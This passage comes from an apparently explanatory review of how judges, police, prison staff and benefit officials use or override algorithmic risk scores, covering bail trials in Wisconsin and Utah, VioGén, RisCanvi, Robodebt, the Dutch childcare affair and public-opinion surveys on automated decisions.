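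All 90 defendants were actually released, so nobody had to guess what any of them would have done if free. But the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail in this comparison, so the result depends partly on her knowledge of U as well as on the algorithm. The comparison also works only for making a lenient judge stricter. To simulate releasing people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about them, and they tried several.

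In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could also narrow racial disparities at the same time.

Judges released defendants whose predicted risk was 75% nearly as often as those whose risk was 48%. Strict judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges were also too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones, which suggests that they focused too much on the current charge. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges. It would have reduced crime more than the judges did, although it had learned only from their decisions. Such a model keeps a judge's regular response to recorded facts and drops the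 effects of both unrecorded facts and noise, so the New York judges lost more to noise than whatever they gained from unrecorded facts.

A court could not achieve both gains in full. They are also upper limits for an algorithm that decides alone. No judge in the study saw its predictions, and judges who often overrode it would achieve less. The figures also do not apply to the tools that courts had bought, because Kleinberg's algorithm was far more elaborate than a points system. It combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

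Ashesh Rambachan (2024) re-analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether the algorithm should replace all their decisions depended on a value judgement about how to weigh jail against missed hearings.

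### Even and odd case numbers in Wisconsin

Finding out what judges do with a risk score requires comparing judges who have it with judges who do not, which a simulation cannot do. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial in real courts, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew which one came next.

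The PSA calculates its scores from the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County the main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go on a written promise to return. Some defendants paid their cash bail and were released. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that had financed the PSA's development, also paid for part of the field trial.

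The published analyses cover 1,891 people at their first arrest during the study, about 40% of the cases enrolled. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with the score followed it 70% of the time. The counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that 70% is how often the judge agreed with a recommendation that was *not* in the file:

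| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Signature bonds in total | 705 | 705 |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by less than six percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The judge became stricter where the score recommended cash bail and more lenient where it recommended a signature bond. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the total number of signature bonds barely changed even though individual decisions did. Compared with the cases without a score, seeing it changed the outcome for about 50 of the 948 defendants.

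The trial also offers a way around the selective labels problem. Cash bail is unnecessary if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody can observe this for defendants who received cash bail. Because case numbers decided who was in which group, the share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these defendants either received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, which is recorded, or received cash bail unnecessarily. If the recorded share is one percentage point higher in one group, the share who received cash bail unnecessarily must be one point lower in that group.

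In Imai and colleagues' data, 52.4% of defendants received a signature bond and were not arrested again when the judge had no risk score, compared with 53.1% when the judge had one. Unnecessary cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points less common with the score. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest were also about 1.1 points less common (21.3% against 22.4%). Together, these differences amount to 1.7 fewer mistakes per hundred defendants, which is well within what chance could produce. After adjusting for defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes, whether the outcome was a new arrest, violent crime or a missed court date.

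The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but a simple comparison of the counts has a margin of error of about seven points. Their adjustments should narrow it, though a court would care about a change much smaller than seven points. The trial rules out a very large change in the judge's accuracy, but not a modest improvement or deterioration.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked how the PSA would have done on its own. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so they could only calculate the highest and lowest possible difference from the judge. The PSA alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary cash bail. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the judge was preferable if one counts an unnecessary cash bail as at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then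 fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. The researchers also gave the PSA's nine facts and other details from its inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

This doesn't contradict the New York study, where an algorithm outperformed judges. The tools, courts and judges differed, so there is no general answer to whether a tool outperforms a judge.

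### Judges who were harsher than the tool

A larger trial has appeared since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treated Dane County as the only one of its kind. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where the researchers randomised by defendant whether the judge received the PSA. Utah's judges make this decision online from the papers, without a hearing, so nobody's manner or clothing can influence them. Most of what remains of U is in the arresting officer's sworn statement, a paragraph or two of text. The researchers obtained these statements and used a language model to account for their content.

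The Utah judges imposed cash bail far more often than the tool recommended. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, they released about 20% of defendants without seeing the score and about 28% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended against release, the score made almost no difference, with 15% released without it and 16% with it. The tool therefore made these judges more lenient overall, whereas in Dane County it had left overall leniency unchanged.

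Whether the Utah judges also decided better depends on values as much as on facts, and Imai and colleagues make the unmeasured aims explicit. They assign penalties to cash bail, to a new arrest and to regret, which applies when the other decision would have turned out well. They then vary these penalties and report which system does better at each setting. The larger the penalty on cash bail, the wider the range of settings in which judges with the score did better. At many settings the data do not show which was better.

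They also criticise risk scores more fundamentally. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, which says nothing about whether bail would help. Imagine one man with a 40% chance of a new arrest if released and 38% on cash bail, and another whose chance is 25% if released and 5% on cash bail. The score puts the man with the 40% risk at the top of the list, but bail prevents far more crime in the other case. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant:

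- "safe" defendants, who will not be arrested again whatever the judge does;
- "preventable" cases, in which only cash bail prevents a new arrest;
- "hopeless" cases, in which a new arrest follows either way;
- "backlash" cases, in which cash bail itself leads to the arrest, for example because raising the money leaves the defendant desperate.

Their analysis of Dane County assumed that backlash cases do not exist. The newer framework allows for such cases, but the researchers have not yet built a tool that sorts defendants this way. Building one would be difficult because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

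### Judges who override well and judges who don't

Judges in both trials often departed from the recommendation, as is common elsewhere. An override is useful if it draws on U and harmful if it draws on ε. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) tried to distinguish the two kinds of override among 62 judges who received a tool's recommendation when deciding bail. Like Kleinberg's team, they relied on the random assignment of cases. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm.

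To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, any aggravating circumstances and the view of a pretrial officer. Adding these facts to a model improved its predictions of the decisions made by judges who outperformed the algorithm, but worsened its predictions for the other judges. The successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, which hardly predicts misconduct.

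In the framework's terms, the successful judges identified the relevant part of U, while their colleagues responded to a fact that looked relevant but wasn't. This evidence is only suggestive because there were 62 judges. It implies that a court that forbade overrides would lose the good ones, and that a court that only counted overrides could not tell the two groups of judges apart.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations. A defendant's age, job and marital status predicted departures towards leniency, and Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. The longer sentences could reflect bias against them, although facts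 missing from the data could also explain part of the difference.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. This was roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted. They present the estimate as tentative, and it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended, if they had been free, as often as free people with the same score.

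They also found that the tool's influence on judges declined over the years, whereas it should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves. The reason for the decline is unclear. Judges may have seen the tool fail, found that nobody minded when they ignored it, or lost interest.

### What before-and-after studies add

Most evidence on whether tools change what judges do comes from comparing courts before and after they adopted a tool, or similar defendants with and without one. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 22 such studies and found that tools were associated with fewer people locked up and less reoffending. The pooled odds ratio for being locked up was 0.63, so if half of defendants were locked up without a tool, about 39% would be with one. For reoffending the ratio was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 27%.

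Viljoen and colleagues nevertheless rated the strength of the evidence as low, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, if a county adopts a risk assessment tool and changes its bail rules in the same year, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the rules. The Dane County trial did not have this problem, and it found no effect on the number of people who received cash bail.

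Spencer Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles for effects on racial and ethnic disparities. They found little evidence that the tools made disparities worse, but they too noted a shortage of good studies. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. They saw hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky, but only about a fifth of the defendants were women, too few for a firm conclusion.

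### Should lawyers stop worrying about automation bias?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence should ease the fear, "notably in legal circles", that risk tools cause automation bias, and they cite Ruschemeier and Hondrich's work as an example of that fear. They point to how often judges override the tools, the null result in Dane County and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. The Utah trial strengthens their case because judges there did not simply follow the tool. They imposed cash bail on 72% of the defendants for whom the score they saw recommended release.

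This is a convincing description of American judges with a points-based score, but it applies less well to officials such as Ruschemeier's employment officer. Judges can usually depart from a risk score without asking anyone, and they have years of practice in giving reasons. In Dane County they also heard from lawyers on both sides. The judges in Utah heard from no one, but the law still left the decision entirely to them. An officer who needs a supervisor's approval for each override works under different pressures, and no trial with judges can show how she responds to them.

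How judges respond to a score also depends on the tool. The PSA relies on nine facts, most of which a judge can find in the file, and its AUC is low enough to leave judges plenty of room to disagree. People in the experiments described earlier became less watchful as their tools became more accurate. Judges who override a crude score half the time might rarely override a much better one, even when it is wrong.

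Even within Dane County, the null result concerns the judge's overall error rate, and the judge could still have over-relied on the score in some cases. Compared with the cases without a score, about 28 more defendants received cash bail when the PSA recommended it. Some of them would probably have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so the judge over-relied on the score in their cases. About 21 others avoided cash bail because the PSA recommended a signature bond, and for some of them the score may have prevented a mistake. Researchers cannot identify any of these people from the trial, because nobody recorded what the judge would have decided in each case before seeing the score. The results show that the harm and the good roughly balanced, within a wide margin of error.

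The trial also cannot rule out that the PSA influenced decisions in cases where the judge did not receive it. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, often on the same day. A judge who reads in hundreds of printouts that earlier missed hearings count heavily may start to look for them in every file. The difference between the two groups would then understate the PSA's effect. Imai and colleagues assume that the score in one case did not affect decisions in another. They defend this assumption by analysing only first arrests and report supporting evidence from their data.

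Looking only at first arrests prevents a defendant's earlier case from affecting his later one, but the same judge decides all the cases, so a score in one could still affect decisions in others. A test of whether the score in one case affects the next decision might detect a short-lived influence, though 1,891 cases may be too few to detect a small one. It would miss a slow change in how the judge reads all files, because that change would affect cases with and without scores equally. The Utah trial has five times as many cases but the same weakness, because its judges also saw scores for some defendants and not others. To detect such a change, researchers would need to compare judges who use the score with judges who never have.

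## Override records, audits and inquiries in public offices

Few public offices have run trials like the ones in Wisconsin and Utah, but their software often stores both the result it calculated and the result an official approved. The override rate is the share of cases in which the two differ. These records cover real cases and every member of staff, and they can span enough years to show a trend like the declining influence of Virginia's sentencing tool.

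Such records do not contain the official's own first judgement, so a low override rate is ambiguous, as it was in the hypothetical offices in the section on ethics. Staff may be deferring to the tool, checking a good tool and finding little to correct, or leaving mistakes in place because an override takes too much effort or annoys a supervisor. Some offices even aim for a low rate. Zerilli and colleagues recommend barring people from changing a system's output on tasks it does much better than they do.

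Three kinds of extra data would help to tell these causes apart:

| Reason for few overrides | Planted mistakes | Later outcomes | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff defer | Staff miss them | Scores often prove wrong where the file held a warning | Short, even for complicated files |
| The tool is good and staff check it | Staff correct them | Scores seldom prove wrong where the file held a warning | Longer for complicated files |
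| Overriding costs too much | Staff notice them but leave them in place | Scores often prove wrong where the file held a warning | Longer for complicated files |

To distinguish the first row from the third, a researcher would have to ask staff for a confidential opinion that triggers no extra form. Somebody would also have to catch the planted mistakes before they affected a real person. None of the offices described below has published all of these data.

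### Job centres in Poland and Austria

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software used eight facts from registration and 15 answers from an interview at a computer, according to the Berlin internet research institute HIIG. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers. Each entry earned 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which offered the least help.

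Officers could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the official figure published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The rate was probably not low because officers trusted the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Those answers came from job centres as a whole, though, not from the individual officers who approved the profiles. Panoptykon's explanations for the low rate included lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react.

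The figure may also miss some corrections. An officer who thought that a woman belonged in the second profile could steer her towards a different one of the 22 answers. The software would then calculate the profile the officer wanted, and the records would show agreement. The officer's attention mattered a great deal to people who got the wrong profile, because the rules shut many of them out of labour market programmes and left them without a right of appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

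Austria's employment service developed a similar system, which estimated each jobseeker's chances from records of earlier jobseekers. People with less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years fell into the lowest of three groups. Counsellors were to make the final decision, and under the service's guidelines they were not to adopt the result without question. The data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, before its planned national start in January 2021, so there is no override rate from routine use, and the courts have had to consider what counsellors would do. A lower court relied on the guidelines and lifted the ban. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established how strongly the score would determine counsellors' decisions.

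### Officers who can only raise the score

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by her partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, and the software assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" (negligible) to "extreme". The level determines how the police protect her and how soon they reassess the case. The deadline is 60 days for low risk, 30 days for medium, seven days for high and 72 hours for extreme.

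Police officers kept the risk level calculated by VioGén in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials also told The New York Times that the figure was about 95%, as reported in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour had hardly changed in ten years or the officials were repeating the old number. Eticas also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, but this doesn't follow from the share of cases, because every officer may override the score occasionally.

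The rules let officers raise the risk level but not lower it, so the record shows agreement even when an officer thinks the software has overestimated the risk. The 5% therefore includes only cases in which an officer thought a woman was in more danger than the software had calculated.

At least some data on outcomes exist for VioGén. According to the interior ministry figures in The New York Times, about 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. At least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

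According to Eticas, between 87% and 94% of active cases had one of these two ratings in each year from 2015 to 2021. If the ratings carried no information, about the same share of the murdered women should have had them. The share in the review was lower, so VioGén does seem to identify some of the danger. The comparison is rough because it mixes different years, and because the police protect women with higher ratings more closely, which may have saved some of them. But more than half of the women in the review were in the groups with the least protection, and an officer could have raised the level in every one of those cases. Calling this deference would require knowing how many of the 55 files contained a warning that the officer should have noticed.

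Raising a risk level also takes police time. Police reassess a woman twice as often after moving her from low to medium risk, and the developers had set the cutoffs partly to match the resources available for protection. Eticas cites the researcher Estévez Mendoza's observation that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no numbers. The government announced an overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so all of these figures describe the earlier version.

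### Who agrees with whom in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used the risk assessment software RisCanvi since 2009. Staff assess each prisoner about every six months, and the software rates the risk of five outcomes, including violence in prison and reoffending. Staff start with a ten-item screening and complete a full 43-item version if the screening shows a high risk or the offence was violent. A professional may change the rating.

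The published override rates come from one official, Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department. Pascual's (2021) *RisCanvi* reports that he told El País that professionals changed the rating in only 1% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes him as saying that the rating matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". Validators, who check the data and the result, made up about 100 of the 750 staff who used the tool. The two statements are compatible, but staff carried out about 175,000 screenings and full assessments between 2010 and 2021, so 1% would mean some 1,750 changed ratings and 5% some 8,700.

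RisCanvi is not good enough to explain such agreement. The data company Dribia audited the algorithm for the Catalan authorities and reported its error rates in *Informe Tiresias* (2024). The full version had rated as high risk only 19% of the prisoners who reoffended after release, and 6% of those who did not. Dribia found the tool comparable to those used abroad. A separate audit the same year found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*). Dribia's error rates describe only the algorithm, not what staff do after seeing a rating, so they can't show whether staff catch its mistakes.

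Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied RisCanvi, told El País that people who receive the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm. But two independent forecasters with the same modest accuracy would make many different mistakes, so they would not agree in 95% or 99% of cases. RisCanvi's staff and algorithm are not independent, because the staff enter the items themselves, including judgements about how impulsive or emotionally unstable a prisoner is. A psychologist who considers a man dangerous can express this in the items, and if the software then rates him a high risk, the rating partly reflects her own judgement. The high agreement may therefore reflect the staff's influence on the score as well as the score's influence on the staff.

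Prisoners care more about what follows from the rating. Prison boards decide on leave and on moves to a more open regime. Camps says that the rating informs these decisions but does not settle them. A high rating may lead to a shorter leave or an electronic tag. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (Pedrosa, 2025) reports that the Catalan boards took 6,645 decisions on classification and about 38,700 on leave in 2023, or 872 a week in total. Pedrosa doubts that the boards, one per prison, can discuss so many cases properly. How often a board grants leave to someone with a high rating would be a better measure of the tool's influence than a validator's 1%.

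The records also leave out everyone staff did not assess. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not done one yet or let it expire.

### Robodebt

Public inquiries can show what an override rate leaves out, such as who wrote the rules and what happened to staff who objected. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Its software compared the income people had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the software divided the annual income equally among the 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

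Suppose a woman earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assume she had earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including those on benefits, and demand money back. Officers had previously investigated such differences themselves, often by asking employers for payslips. From 2016, recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

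In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful. By then it had claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Little of this was automation bias, because the software did the division correctly and, in the automated version, no officer had to approve a debt before the letter went out. The findings on human review concern the people who could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department that the new process left out checks that would have caught false debts. From the same year, members of the tribunal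 that heard appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in the tribunal's higher division, whose decisions are public, and kept using averaging for everyone else. Later versions of the scheme gave staff a larger part, but averaging continued, and staff involvement did not make it lawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

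Dutch parents receive an advance towards the cost of childcare, and the tax administration can reclaim it. From 2013 the administration used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. Employees manually examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the employees received no information about why an application had scored highly.

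A person did review the flagged cases, but knew only that the computer had found something suspicious and could not check the basis for that suspicion. This could easily lead a reviewer to see a missing signature as a sign of fraud. A count of how often employees cleared flagged parents would also omit the parents whom the model had not flagged, whose files might have contained just as many mistakes.

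The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. Its main findings concern the rules and the people who applied them. Officials demanded the whole year's benefit back for small mistakes, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also treated every client of a suspected childcare agency as a suspect. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, said in 2017 that the administration had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The government resigned in January 2021.

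Better software would not have protected most of these parents. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families the employees examined, but those families would still have had to repay everything. In each country, a staff member identified the problem in 2017, more than two years before the government conceded, and her warning would not have appeared in any override record.

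### Call screeners and a faulty score

Staff sometimes correct for a faulty tool's errors without being told about the fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records on the family. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been.

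Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where it called for an investigation and departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The fault was much like the mistakes researchers plant in experiments, except that it was accidental and the cases involved real families. The study counts a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have calculated without the fault, so it shows that screeners noticed faulty calculations, not that they made the right decision about the child. They could notice them because they had heard the caller's account, which was not part of the score, and could look up the family's records.

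### Laboratories, courts and offices

Laboratory results are mixed. Clinicians rejected most of the good advice in several studies, while radiologists followed much of the bad advice they received. American judges often depart from risk scores. In Dane County, the judge departed from the recommendation in 24% of cases with a score, and in Utah, judges imposed cash bail on 72% of the defendants whose score recommended release. The offices reported override rates of 5% or less.

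The gap is partly due to different definitions of an override. A judge departs from a recommendation by making a different decision, while staff using VioGén or RisCanvi override the score by changing it, which nobody asks a judge to do. If researchers compared Catalan leave decisions with the RisCanvi ratings, they might find as many departures as in Wisconsin. The Dane County figures also include a baseline of decisions made without the score, and seeing the score reduced the judge's disagreement with it by only a fifth. No office has published what its staff would have decided without a score.

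Some of the gap may still be real, and there are four common explanations for it.

Staff discretion to override algorithmic systems varies. Judges may decide as they see fit, officers using VioGén may not lower a score, and Robodebt's software issued debts without asking anyone. Where the rules forbid overrides, we can't infer anything about the staff from the lack of them. But Polish officers were allowed to change a profile and almost never did, so formal permission alone does not ensure that staff will override the system.

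Heavy workloads may explain why officials seldom override algorithms. The Catalan boards' 872 decisions a week and the reports from the pandemic fit this explanation. The Utah judges fit it less well, since they often disagreed with the score even though they had only short documents to go on. Comparing busy and quiet weeks in the same office would test the explanation better than comparing offices with courts.

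**The duty to justify a departure.** Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* that, in both Spanish systems, officials who contradict the software must defend their decision alone if it goes wrong, while those who follow it can blame the protocol. His examples include an official blamed for lowering the alert level of an abuser who then attacks again, but VioGén does not let officers lower the calculated score. Fear of blame should instead lead them to raise it, as it may have made the Utah judges stricter than their tool. Officers rarely do so, and the extra police work that follows may deter them. In Allegheny County, screeners who had to ask a supervisor still departed from faulty scores, although the requirement may have made them do so less often.

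Professional standing does not seem to fully explain the differences in how people override these tools. Judges are independent and used to giving reasons, whereas the prison's director chairs a Catalan prison board, and the prison administration or a judge must approve many of its decisions. But RisCanvi's users include psychologists and lawyers, who have considerable standing and still almost never change a rating. The call screeners had less standing than either group and corrected the tool more visibly, and they had information from the telephone call that the software lacked.

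## Surveys and political studies of whether to use algorithmic systems

Polish employment officers could approve or change a jobseeker's profile, but the government had made the earlier decision to introduce profiling. Citizens seldom have a direct say in such decisions, but their opinions can affect which systems stay in use and how willingly people comply with the results. Psychologists and political scientists therefore study which systems citizens would accept. Political scientists also study why governments adopt these systems and sometimes abandon them.

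### Ten choices between two algorithms

Asking people directly what they want from police software reveals little, because most will say it should be accurate, open to inspection and cheap. In a survey experiment, researchers describe a system differently to different groups. If they assign the descriptions at random, any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance comes from the descriptions. In a choice-based conjoint, a design from market research, each person chooses repeatedly between options that differ in several features. The choices show how much of one feature people would give up for another.

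Members of the FATAL4JUSTICE? project used this design to find out how much Germans care about accountability. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022), they report two studies, one with about 600 participants and one with 2,661. The participants came from an online panel that matched the population aged 18 to 74 by gender, age and region. In the first study, they read about software that predicts burglaries in squares of 500 by 500 metres over the next five days. Ten times, they chose between two versions of the software or no software at all. The versions differed in four ways:

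- The software predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- Only the software company knew how it worked, or the police also understood its general logic, or independent experts had tested it thoroughly.
- The developers did not involve stakeholders (the people with an interest in the system), or asked for their opinion, or asked for their consent.
- It cost each household 6, 12 or 18 euros a year.

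Participants valued transparency towards the police about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries in every 100. The researchers estimated that people choosing between two otherwise identical versions of the software would pick the transparent one about two times in three. If one version predicted ten more burglaries per 100, they would pick it more than four times in five. Participants preferred software that predicted 10 burglaries in 100, with no transparency or involvement, to having no such software. They valued scrutiny by independent experts no more than insight by the police, and being asked for consent no more than being asked for an opinion.

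König and colleagues conclude that people will trade accountability for small gains in effectiveness and are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. But software that predicts 5 burglaries in 100 would have to predict nearly 10, almost twice as many, to make up for a lack of transparency. The conclusion also depends on how much the products on offer differ in performance. If two products differed by only two burglaries per 100, the same estimates imply that most people would choose the transparent one.

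The survey also gave participants no information about false alarms. Software that flagged every square in the city would predict all 100 burglaries, but the police would learn nothing from it. The researchers used one simple measure to avoid overloading people, which is reasonable in an online survey. But false alarms would bring extra police attention to residents of wrongly flagged areas, and independent testing is one way to discover these errors. Participants might have valued independent testing more had they known how often the software was wrong.

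### Support without a yardstick

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to burglary software or software that predicts skin cancer, and to a low (5 to 15 in 100) or high (85 to 95) range of performance. People made similar choices for both uses. Transparency was worth about 4 points of performance in the low range and more than 6 in the high range.

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, analyse what appears to be the same survey. After making their choices, respondents rated their general support for such software on a scale from 0 to 1. Average support differed little between the burglary software (0.62) and the skin cancer software (0.66). It was also only 0.02 to 0.03 higher among respondents who had seen the high-performing versions than among those who had seen the low-performing ones.

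People therefore cared a great deal about performance when they could compare two versions, but hardly at all when they couldn't. König and colleagues attribute this to people not knowing what counts as good performance, and infer that policymakers have considerable freedom to present an algorithm as effective. Broad support for a system in a survey is thus weak evidence that the public has judged it to work.

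Discomfort with technology had the strongest association with support. People who cared more about security or health, or trusted the responsible institutions more, were more supportive. Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that these attitudes matter much more than performance, but their comparison exaggerates the gap. They compare the effect of seeing better software with the difference in support between people with the lowest and highest possible trust, and few people are at either extreme. By their figures, somebody whose trust is one standard deviation above average would be about 0.03 more supportive, which is about the same as the effect of performance. They also did not randomise trust, so something else may explain its association with support.

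One difference between the two uses was that people who want government to be transparent were less supportive of the burglary software, but not of the skin cancer software. This may be because the police can restrict people's freedom. It may also reflect a public debate about police violence at the time of the survey.

### How much human involvement seems fair

Unlike these surveys, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) varied how much the human decides. Each of its 1,598 participants, all American online workers, read about one of four procedures in three settings: police searches in areas at risk of violent assaults, school admissions, and the placement of refugees where they are likely to find work. They rated the procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

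| Procedure | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human analyses every case and decides, without a computer | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A computer analyses every case; a human always does so too, then decides | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A computer analyses every case; a human only sometimes does so too, then decides | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer analyses every case and decides; no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

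People rated the combination of a computer and a diligent human as fairest, largely because they expected it to be more accurate. They rated the fully automated procedure lowest, and differences in expected accuracy didn't explain this. Something other than fear of mistakes must therefore count against it, as people who defend a right to a human decision on grounds of dignity would expect. But the differences in ratings are small, and all four procedures scored above the midpoint of the scale. The sample was 63% male and highly educated.

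Respondents rated a procedure in which a human usually just follows the computer about as fair as one in which a human works without a computer, so they might not have objected much to the Polish job centres and Catalan prisons on this point. But an office can say it uses the most popular procedure while its staff work as in the third row, and respondents can rate only the description. The most popular procedure is also the most expensive, because the human repeats all of the computer's work. The German respondents had to consider costs in euros, whereas the American respondents could choose human attention at no cost.

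Results from other surveys differ on whether people prefer humans or machines. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study in which students rated university admissions by algorithm as fairer than those by a committee. In another, public employees found human decisions fairer for complex tasks and algorithmic ones for simple tasks. Black Americans preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black members. These differences probably arise partly because people compare the machine with the particular humans they expect to meet.

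Findings on human involvement are more consistent. *Algorithmic governance* reports survey experiments on child protection with 842 top-level Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens. Both transparency and human discretion made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

### What people expect of a machine judge

People's expectations of how machines reason may contribute to their unease about automated decisions. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) reports six experiments with 2,664 Americans. In the first four, a bus had killed a woman's dog, and participants predicted whether a human judge or an autonomous computer would find the Blue Bus Company guilty. In one version, a witness who identifies buses correctly 85% of the time said the bus was blue. In the other, the company owned 85% of the buses in the area.

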